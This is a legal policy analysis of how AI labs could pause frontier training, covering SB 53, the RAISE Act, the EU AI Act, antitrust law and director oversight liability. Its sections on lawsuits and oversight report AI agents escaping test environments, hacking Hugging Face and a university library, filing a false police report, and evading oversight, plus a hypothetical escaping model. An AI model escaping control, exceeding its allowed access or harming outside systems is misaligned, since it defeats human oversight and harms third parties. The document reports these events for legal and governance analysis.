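|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | It gives no express power to do so | Yes, once it takes effect |
| EU AI Act | In force for the most capable models | They can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, but have no express power to stop training | Indirectly, through a code of practice |
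| Federal AI legislation | Only drafts | No | No |

#### California

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework (California Legislature, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). A developer counts as large if it has used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. The framework must describe how the lab sets danger thresholds and reduces risks, but the lab chooses the thresholds and decides what to do when a model crosses them.

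Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a lab's failure to follow its framework. The law gives no official the power to stop a training run or a release. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the law with SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. That bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

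California could still obtain a halt under other laws, for example through the attorney general's November lawsuit against OpenAI. An injunction in that case would give OpenAI's directors the same defense against stockholders that a regulator's order would. But customers could argue that OpenAI's own conduct caused the injunction.

#### New York

New York's legislature originally passed a RAISE Act that would have banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to change it. The amendments she signed in March 2026 aligned the law with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

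The New York Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to make and enforce rules under the Act. It could require more detailed frameworks, but a lab would probably challenge a rule that let the department halt training. The maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act comes closest to a government order to pause. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must test these models, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

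Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine for refusing is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $60 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.8 billion.

These powers fit a release pause or a withdrawal much better than a training pause, and they apply only to the EU market. If the Commission ordered a model's withdrawal and the lab removed it worldwide, a customer in Texas could argue that no order had prevented the lab from serving American users.

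The Commission can also make a developer's own offer to reduce a risk legally binding. A lab could use this to make a voluntary pause enforceable, which would help its directors justify the pause to stockholders. But suppliers and customers would object that the lab had volunteered to be bound.

Developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, but they judge this themselves, under frameworks they have written.

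#### Washington

Congress hasn't passed a law that requires pauses or overrides state AI laws. In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A lab could challenge a decision to block a release in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws and require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators hadn't published the bill's text, and the reported blocking power covered releases, not training.

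Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a House draft from June would override state laws for three years. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing its framework requirement, a lab's legally binding promise to pause would become voluntary again. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thought this could bring a federal standard but wouldn't end the patchwork of state rules.

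### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI slowed Astra down under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it adopted voluntarily. SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the law and published in May 2026. Not For Private Gain called the newer document "watered-down" and complained that it omits the commitment to stop development.

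The texts support that complaint. Both documents define the most dangerous level of hacking ability in almost the same words. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework contains no such instruction.

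| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| If a model is too dangerous | Halt development at the "Critical" level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Don't deploy the model until safeguards make the risk acceptable |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant new AI agents | Covers some models, for the risk that they evade oversight |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
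| If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own requirements under strict conditions | No equivalent exception |
| Penalty under SB 53 for not following it | None directly | Up to $1 million per violation |

The newer framework covers much smaller disasters and includes harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had moved out of the Preparedness Framework, so "watered-down" isn't a fair description of every difference.

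The framework also allows OpenAI to approve "continued development" of a model when the remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator could infer that OpenAI must stop when the risk is unacceptable. This argument would be stronger in the EU, where the code of practice links continued development to acceptable risk, than in California. OpenAI could reply that the framework mainly covers deployed models and forbids only deployment when the risk is too high. OpenAI had already written an explicit halt clause for the Preparedness Framework and could have copied it into this one if it had wanted the same rule.

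In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) doesn't specifically explain the omission. It says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", and that the newer document applies relevant parts of that approach to specific regulations. If this is the reason, OpenAI still promises to halt development, but California can't fine it simply for breaking the promise.

The voluntary promise had some effect, since OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development in August. But how OpenAI applied the policy also shows why a company might not want a state to enforce it. The Preparedness Framework calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached that level. It had not made that update when it restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, four days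 before announcing that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI reported that it had adopted new safety and security requirements before the restart. Not For Private Gain objected that the company was improvising safeguards it should have specified in advance. If the halt clause had been in the legally binding framework, a court might have had to decide whether OpenAI restarted too early.

### Why labs may promise less

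A binding promise to pause protects directors who want to keep it, because they can tell stockholders that the law required them to stop. But if they knowingly ignored the promise, they would be breaking the law and would lose the protection of an exculpation clause. For a large lab, that would matter far more than a $1 million fine.

The safest legal advice is therefore to put only what the law requires into the binding framework and keep more ambitious promises elsewhere. SB 53 doesn't require a halt clause, so a lab can leave one out of that framework, though METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had listed conditions for halting development as a common feature of labs' voluntary policies. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

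OpenAI had some experience of the risk before it published its newer framework. In February 2026 a watchdog accused it of violating SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the violation. No public evidence shows that this dispute led it to leave out the halt clause.

A lab's voluntary promises can have legal consequences under SB 53, which bans materially false or misleading statements about how a lab manages catastrophic risks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A lab could violate that ban by advertising a halt policy it had secretly abandoned, but would not violate it by openly changing the policy.

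Lawmakers could remove much of the incentive to promise less by requiring every large lab to include a halt clause and setting minimum conditions for it. OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules, arguing that AI-accelerated development demands "more than voluntary commitments". In September it also said it was working on a framework for the safety documentation it thinks developers should produce before continuing frontier training. That documentation rule would give OpenAI's directors much more legal protection if the company put it in the binding framework.

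### The same halt under three legal regimes

Suppose an ordinary Delaware corporation stops training its next model from January to June. It owes a supplier $500 million a month for the training capacity under a take-or-pay contract. It has also promised a customer the new model by 1 April and must pay $1 million for every week the model is late. The halt delays the model by 26 weeks. Both contracts contain the sample force majeure clause above, and the customer's late fees count as damages for delay.

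| | Voluntary halt | Halt required by the lab's own binding framework | Halt ordered by a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholders | Directors need to believe the halt benefits the company, and rely on the business judgment rule | Directors can answer that the law required the halt, but may have to explain why they kept the promise | Directors have a nearly complete defense |
| Supplier | Lab owes $3 billion | Lab owes $3 billion | Lab owes $3 billion |
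| Customer | Lab owes $26 million | Lab probably owes $26 million | Lab owes nothing if it wasn't responsible for the order |

The framework protects directors less than a government order does because the lab can change the framework. SB 53 allows a lab to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A stockholder could therefore argue that the board should have removed the halt clause before it cost the lab $3 billion. The directors would have a good answer if they had recorded a business reason for keeping the clause, such as preserving the trust of customers and regulators.

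The customer could similarly argue that the lab wrote the rule, could have amended it, and knew about it when it promised the model for April. The lab could avoid this problem by writing the framework into the contract, so that a halt under the framework automatically postpones the delivery date.

The regulator's order saves the lab $26 million out of a possible $3.026 billion, or less than 1%. If the compute contract had no sentence about payment and the lab could still use 40% of the chips, the lab might persuade a court to follow *Hitz* and reduce the bill to $1.2 billion. Its case would be stronger if the order also barred the supplier from providing the capacity, because the supplier then could not deliver what it had sold.

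A public benefit corporation (PBC) would owe its supplier and customer the same amounts as a conventional corporation. Its directors would gain less from a legal duty to pause, because the PBC safe harbor should already protect them if they pause voluntarily after properly weighing the interests involved.

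## Would labs break competition law by agreeing to pause together?

If the leading labs agreed to stop training or hold back models, they would probably break American antitrust law. Safety is a weak defense, because the Supreme Court won't accept the argument that competition itself is dangerous. Labs have more freedom to set common safety standards or share test results, and they can safely lobby Congress together for a law that makes them all stop.

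A joint pause is attractive because a lab that stops alone may lose customers to a rival that builds an equally dangerous model. If every leading lab stops, none of them falls behind. But customers depend on competition between the labs for better and cheaper products, so an agreement to suspend that competition is legally suspect.

### Agreements that courts condemn and agreements that they weigh

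Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, and they have two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", including those between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. The plaintiff has to prove that the agreement existed but not that it did any harm.

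Courts weigh most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, often with evidence that the parties dominate the market. The defendants can then point to benefits for competition, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefits.

A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output. Labs would reply that courts should condemn outright only the kinds of agreement they know well, and no court has ruled on an AI safety pause. Even if a judge accepted this, the labs could still lose under the rule of reason, because together they dominate the market and the agreement would be meant to delay better products.

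Labs that agreed to pause together would want to argue that the delay protects the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept "a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable" and left any exception to Congress.

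A lab that defends a joint halt by saying the AI race is too dangerous is making the engineers' argument. It would do better to argue that a particular rule improves competition, for example by giving customers a reliable way to compare how safe models are, though that argument suits a testing standard much better than a halt.

Customers harmed by an illegal agreement can recover three times their losses, and each member of the agreement can owe the whole amount. If a six-month pause made subscriptions worth $2 a month less to 10 million customers than they would otherwise have been, the customers would lose $120 million and the labs would owe $360 million. The customers' main difficulty would be proving what an unbuilt model would have been worth to them. The Justice Department can also prosecute, usually for per se violations, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years.

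An exculpation clause wouldn't protect directors who knowingly approved an illegal agreement, however good their motives.

### The European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to some of their other cooperation, such as a standard design for a tank's filler neck. Labs could similarly expect it to treat a shared testing method more leniently than a shared limit on performance.

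EU law allows an otherwise illegal agreement if it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, imposes only necessary restrictions and leaves substantial competition in place. A pause that included every leading lab would be hard to justify under the last condition. The maximum fine for an illegal agreement is 10% of worldwide revenue, or $6 billion for a lab with $60 billion in revenue.

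### Six ways to slow down, from most to least risky

#### An agreed halt

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed a scheme in which a lab pauses some of its work when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other labs learn of the result and pause related work, and all resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement among the labs, a single auditor for all of them, or a legal requirement. Alaga and Schuett noted that antitrust law could be an obstacle, and the version based on an agreement is the most exposed to it.

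In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. Unlike pollution controls, the technology that labs would agree to delay might endanger the public. That difference might persuade officials not to sue, but after *Professional Engineers* it is a poor defense in court.

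OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI raises a similar problem. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) discusses that promise among other forms of AI cooperation and warns that even cooperation with a public purpose could raise competition concerns. OpenAI would take less legal risk by deciding to stop on its own than by negotiating the terms with the rival.

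#### Shared capability limits

Labs could keep training but agree not to build models above a certain level of ability. They would still compete on price, speed and reliability, so they would have a better case than if they agreed to a complete halt. But the agreement would cap the quality of their products, much as the German carmakers' agreement did. Labs would also want to check that nobody was cheating, and cartels commonly monitor their members' output for the same reason.

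#### Common safety standards

Courts often accept industry standards, provided that companies don't use them to exclude rivals. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with 230 new members to vote down a competing plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. A standard for AI labs would carry less antitrust risk if independent experts helped write it, small companies could join, and each lab decided for itself when to release a model that met it.

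#### Exchanging test results

Courts generally weigh the harms and benefits of information sharing between competitors instead of condemning it outright. A lab takes little legal risk by warning rivals that a type of training makes models deceptive, but much more by telling them when its next model will launch, because they could then relax their own schedules. Labs can reduce the risk by sending results to an outside evaluator, who passes on only what the others need for safety.

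#### Parallel unilateral pauses

Rivals can lawfully do the same thing at the same time if each decides independently. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behavior alone isn't enough to allege a conspiracy. But an agreement needn't be written down. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager sent eight film distributors the same letter of demands, which named all eight. The Court found a conspiracy because each went along with the plan knowing the others had been invited to join.

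Promising to pause only if rivals do is legally riskier for a lab than promising to pause regardless, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated a conditional public offer as an invitation to collude. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had told investors that the company would raise prices if its only major rival cooperated. A leading lab quoted in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, said it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

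The safest record for antitrust purposes would show that a lab paused because of its own test results and would have done so whatever its rivals did. But stockholders have the most reason to dislike this kind of pause. If the board reassures them by recording that rivals will stop too, it creates evidence that an antitrust plaintiff could use.

#### A pause required by statute

If labs pause because Congress orders them to, they aren't making an agreement with one another. They can also lobby together for the order, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act generally doesn't apply to joint efforts to obtain legislation. They must still wait for the law to pass before pausing together.

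### What the labs proposed in 2026

Anthropic called in June for a way to slow or pause AI development. In an essay that month, Amodei wrote that the company had previously supported laws requiring only disclosure, because detailed rules written too early might miss the real risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he now wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. If the government blocks a model, there is no antitrust problem, because the labs have not made an agreement with each other.

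On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Labs would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek cooperation with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require other labs to do the same. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies would be "legally challenging". He asked the US government to mediate the labs' discussions or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

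Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a California federal court. They alleged that the companies formed an illegal agreement, largely in public, when Sam Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers want to represent paying users nationwide. They didn't object to the labs asking for regulation or an exemption.

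The subscribers' case is weak on the reported facts. A lab can praise a proposal without promising to carry it out, and much of this one asked for government action. OpenAI paused training eight days after the essay, but a security incident that day gave it an independent reason. The subscribers' best evidence may be Amodei's argument that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant that a careful lab wouldn't be at a disadvantage for its care, but a plaintiff would say he was describing the benefits of not having to compete.

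Altman was less worried about the law. He replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work, though he welcomed consistent federal safety requirements. But two days after the essay, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* that OpenAI had also asked Congress to clarify whether a coordinated slowdown would be illegal.

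In November, Amodei put more weight on legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for a law covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the pace of frontier development generally. If Congress set the pace, labs wouldn't need to agree on it among themselves.

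OpenAI leaders Altman and Greg Brockman instead proposed on 30 November that labs agree to limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They addressed the proposal first to other labs, not to governments. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the shared measure a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A score of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

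Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Discussing how to measure models is fairly safe under competition law, but agreeing on a maximum score would set a shared capability limit, and the labs would need legal protection before adopting one.

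### Has anyone offered them protection?

No authority in the United States or the EU appears to have offered clearance or an exemption by early December. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The labs nevertheless approached Congress and regulators about a broad one, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

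The White House persuaded six AI companies to sign a voluntary accord on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which does not encourage a pause. Officials' approval also cannot replace a statute granting immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known about their plan to support prices. The Supreme Court answered that they would have no immunity even if officials had "winked at" it.

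Labs may need an antitrust exemption less often than they suggest. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes let them cooperate with varying degrees of protection. For instance, labs can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, though customers can still sue. Companies that register a joint research project under a 1984 law are judged under the rule of reason and pay only single damages if they lose, but that law is meant for joint research, not for agreements to stop.

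The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defense, and gives participants that follow the rules a defense against antitrust claims. A joint pause might qualify if the government considered uncontrolled AI a threat to national security, but an administration that wants labs to keep developing AI is unlikely to sponsor one.

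Legal scholars have proposed a middle course between these routes and a full exemption. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny can deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. In March 2026, Lawfare suggested that the Justice Department and the FTC issue guidance promising to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Such guidance would help with testing and research, but it would do much less for a joint halt, which could still fail under the rule of reason and which private plaintiffs could still challenge.

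### Would a joint pause protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that the leading labs want to stop the race while they are ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was leading and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing down. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse". Ferguson worried that costly regulations would keep new companies out while an exemption let the existing ones cooperate.

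In August, Amodei responded to similar criticism by saying that Anthropic's proposals were designed to disadvantage frontier companies, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* This is a good answer for some designs, such as a limit on capability, which binds the most advanced lab first and lets smaller rivals keep improving until they reach it. If Anthropic stopped for a year at such a limit, a competitor a year behind could catch up.

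The answer is much weaker if the rules also burden companies below the limit. A team of embedded evaluators might be a trivial expense for a trillion-dollar company but unaffordable for a startup. A limit could also help the leading companies financially, because they could all spend less on training without fear of losing customers to one another.

*AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) includes a debate over whether existing law can separate genuine safety cooperation from collusion. It probably can for testing standards, where a court can ask whether outsiders had a fair chance to comply. An agreement to pause eliminates competition even if it is sincere, so a court can't uphold it because the labs meant well. If Congress wanted to allow a pause, it could address critics' suspicion by exempting only small, clearly defined agreements, putting a public body in charge of the limit,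 and making the exemption expire unless lawmakers renewed it.

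## Could a lab be liable for not pausing?

A lab could be liable for harm it causes by not pausing, but its directors would rarely have to pay damages themselves. In Delaware, directors are liable for poor oversight only if they make no good-faith effort to monitor a central risk or knowingly ignore warnings about it. A more immediate risk for the company is that a court might order a halt the board had rejected, since California, Florida and a group of nonprofits have asked judges to restrict AI development.

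### When directors don't watch or don't listen

The Delaware Court of Chancery described this duty of oversight in *Caremark* (1996), and the state's supreme court later treated it as part of the duty of loyalty. Directors breach it if they never set up a system for learning about the company's main risks, or if they have one and consciously ignore the "red flags" it produces. Either failure is a form of bad faith, so an exculpation clause doesn't protect them.

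In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied this duty to Blue Bell, which made only ice cream. A listeria outbreak linked to its products had killed three people in 2015. Blue Bell recalled everything it sold, laid off over a third of its staff and needed a rescue investment. A stockholder alleged that managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The court let the claim proceed. Because food safety was "mission critical", it wasn't enough that the company complied with food regulations and that the board heard about general operations.

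Suppose a lab's safety staff report that a model in training has twice escaped its test environment and broken into another company's computers. Keeping control of its models is as central to a lab as food safety is to an ice cream maker like Blue Bell. If the directors never hear about the escapes because nobody is required to tell them, they are in the same position as Blue Bell's board. If they read the report and do nothing, they have ignored a red flag.

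But if they question the staff, approve stronger monitoring and let training continue, they are probably not liable, even if the model later does something much worse. The duty requires them to respond honestly to the warning, but not necessarily by pausing.

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) get little extra legal protection if they ignore a warning. The PBC safe harbor covers decisions that balance competing interests, and a board that never considered the danger has not made such a decision.

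### Why oversight claims seldom succeed

The judge who decided *Caremark* called failure of oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. The stockholder has to allege specific facts showing bad faith, usually from board minutes alone. Evidence that engineers or managers knew about a danger doesn't prove that the directors did. At SpaceX, the stockholder would also need to own 3% of the shares to sue.

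Courts are also reluctant to use oversight claims to punish directors for taking business risks. In an attack discovered in 2020, Russian hackers corrupted SolarWinds software and used it to reach the company's customers. Stockholders sued, alleging that the board had received no cybersecurity report for 26 months. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022 because they hadn't shown bad faith or connected the board's failure to any violation of law by SolarWinds.

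A lab's directors might find it harder to win on that ground. SolarWinds was hacked, whereas a lab's own models may hack others. California's SB 53 also turns some safety failures into legal violations. The law requires large labs to give employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers, and to share those reports with directors at least once a quarter, which will make it harder for directors to claim that they didn't know.

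The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. Those signs would support an oversight claim only if they had reached the directors and been ignored.

The directors had clearer warnings afterwards. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told Sam Altman, who is also a director, to preserve records and halt certain high-risk cybersecurity tests, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. In their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they complained that OpenAI hadn't confirmed that its test environment was isolated. If stockholders sued over what OpenAI did next, its directors could point to the training pauses it announced in August and September.

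### The current cases

None of the actions in the table is an oversight claim. They are mostly against the companies, and the people bringing them don't need to own shares.

| Action | Legal basis | What it seeks | Stage | Could it halt development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four nonprofits against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, 12 November 2026 | California's unfair competition law, including a public nuisance argument | An order against developing or deploying new models | No ruling by 13 November | Yes |
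| California against OpenAI, 16 November 2026 | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Changes to OpenAI's practices, penalties and surrender of profits | Recently filed | Yes, at OpenAI |
| Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman, 1 June 2026 | Consumer protection, negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance | Damages, penalties and a ban on new models without independent safeguards | Request for a temporary order pending on 13 November | Yes, at OpenAI |
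| Eight other states against OpenAI, 14 October 2026 | Consumer protection | Changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages; some also seek limits on self-improving models | Separate cases in state courts | Some could |
| Private injury suits against OpenAI | Mainly negligence, defective design and failure to warn | Damages, and sometimes changes to ChatGPT | Dozens of cases | Very unlikely |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Federal consumer protection law | Documents and testimony | Investigation | Only if it leads to a case or settlement |

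#### The nonprofits' suit

The broadest demand comes from four nonprofits: the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the labs have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. Its examples include an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

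Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits challenge. Three involve deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other computers or can escape control. The other two are developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence and letting AI improve itself. No American statute specifically bans the last two, so the hacking claim looks stronger. But a judge who accepted only that claim might order better containment instead of a general freeze.

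The nonprofits must also show that the labs' conduct cost them money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's supreme court accepted a similar theory in 2023, in a doctors' association's suit against an insurer. The labs could still argue that the legislature should decide whether society builds more powerful AI.

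#### The states' suits

California's case against OpenAI is narrower and probably stronger. The attorney general doesn't need to show that his office lost money, and he relies on a documented hack that he says lasted about two and a half days. He also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards while training and testing its models, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If he wins, a judge could forbid certain training until OpenAI secures it properly, which would amount to a training pause.

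Florida's attorney general wants a court to halt ChatGPT development before trial. A federal judge returned the state's suit against OpenAI to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), and two weeks later the attorney general asked for a temporary injunction. He argued that OpenAI's leaders had already endorsed restraint and "asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). OpenAI replied that policies should apply to the whole industry (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). A company can support an industry-wide rule without agreeing to stop alone. OpenAI had also announced its September training pause before Florida filed the request, so the request can't have caused the pause.

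The eight other states mainly object to ChatGPT itself, accusing OpenAI of making it overly agreeable and of misleading the public about its safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. The financial risk could be large. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reported that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety shortly before these suits. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Its total penalties would therefore depend on how the court counted violations.

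#### Injury suits and the federal inquiry

By October, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In one, a woman alleges that ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions. She wants punitive damages and an order to stop ChatGPT from providing therapy, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. OpenAI could obey that order without pausing any training. Another plaintiff says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported that she is disputing OpenAI's free speech defense in federal court.

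The FTC hasn't accused OpenAI or Anthropic of breaking the law. On 14 October it sent both labs demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

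The FTC can ask a court to stop unfair or deceptive practices, and it can negotiate limits in a settlement. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the FTC accused it of failing to prevent harm from false matches. The settlement shows that a consumer protection case can lead a company to stop using a technology, though stopping a retailer from using one tool is a much smaller step than stopping a lab from training models.

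### Why harm to outsiders weighs less on directors

If a lab's model disables a hospital's computers, the hospital can sue the lab but generally not its directors. Stockholders can bring an oversight claim over the same incident, but only for the company's losses. Directors and executives can be personally liable to outsiders if they take part in the wrongdoing themselves, so it matters that Florida's case names Altman as a defendant.

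The hospital must also prove that the lab caused its losses. If a criminal used the model, the lab can blame the criminal and argue that a rival's model would have worked just as well. The hospital would have an easier case if the model had acted by itself, especially if the lab's own records linked the attack to the model.

Limited liability caps what stockholders can lose. Suppose a lab is worth $1.5 trillion, and continuing to train carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion. But stockholders can't lose more than the value of their shares, so their expected loss is only $15 billion. A pause that removed the risk at a cost of $20 billion would be well worth it for the world but not for stockholders.

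Insurance further protects directors, because companies usually buy policies that cover directors' legal costs and settlements. When Boeing's directors settled an oversight suit over the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people, insurers paid the $237.5 million. Victims of an AI disaster might have no comparable source of money. In a November filing quoted by the nonprofits, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

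### Does a written warning make a pause the safer choice?

There is a good argument that a lab could be liable if it continues despite a written warning from its own staff and the model hurts someone. Plaintiffs will use the warning to show that the company knew of the danger, which can support punitive damages and help prove a public nuisance in California. The state's attorney general has already quoted current and former OpenAI employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Directors who pause because of such a warning can rely on the business judgment rule.

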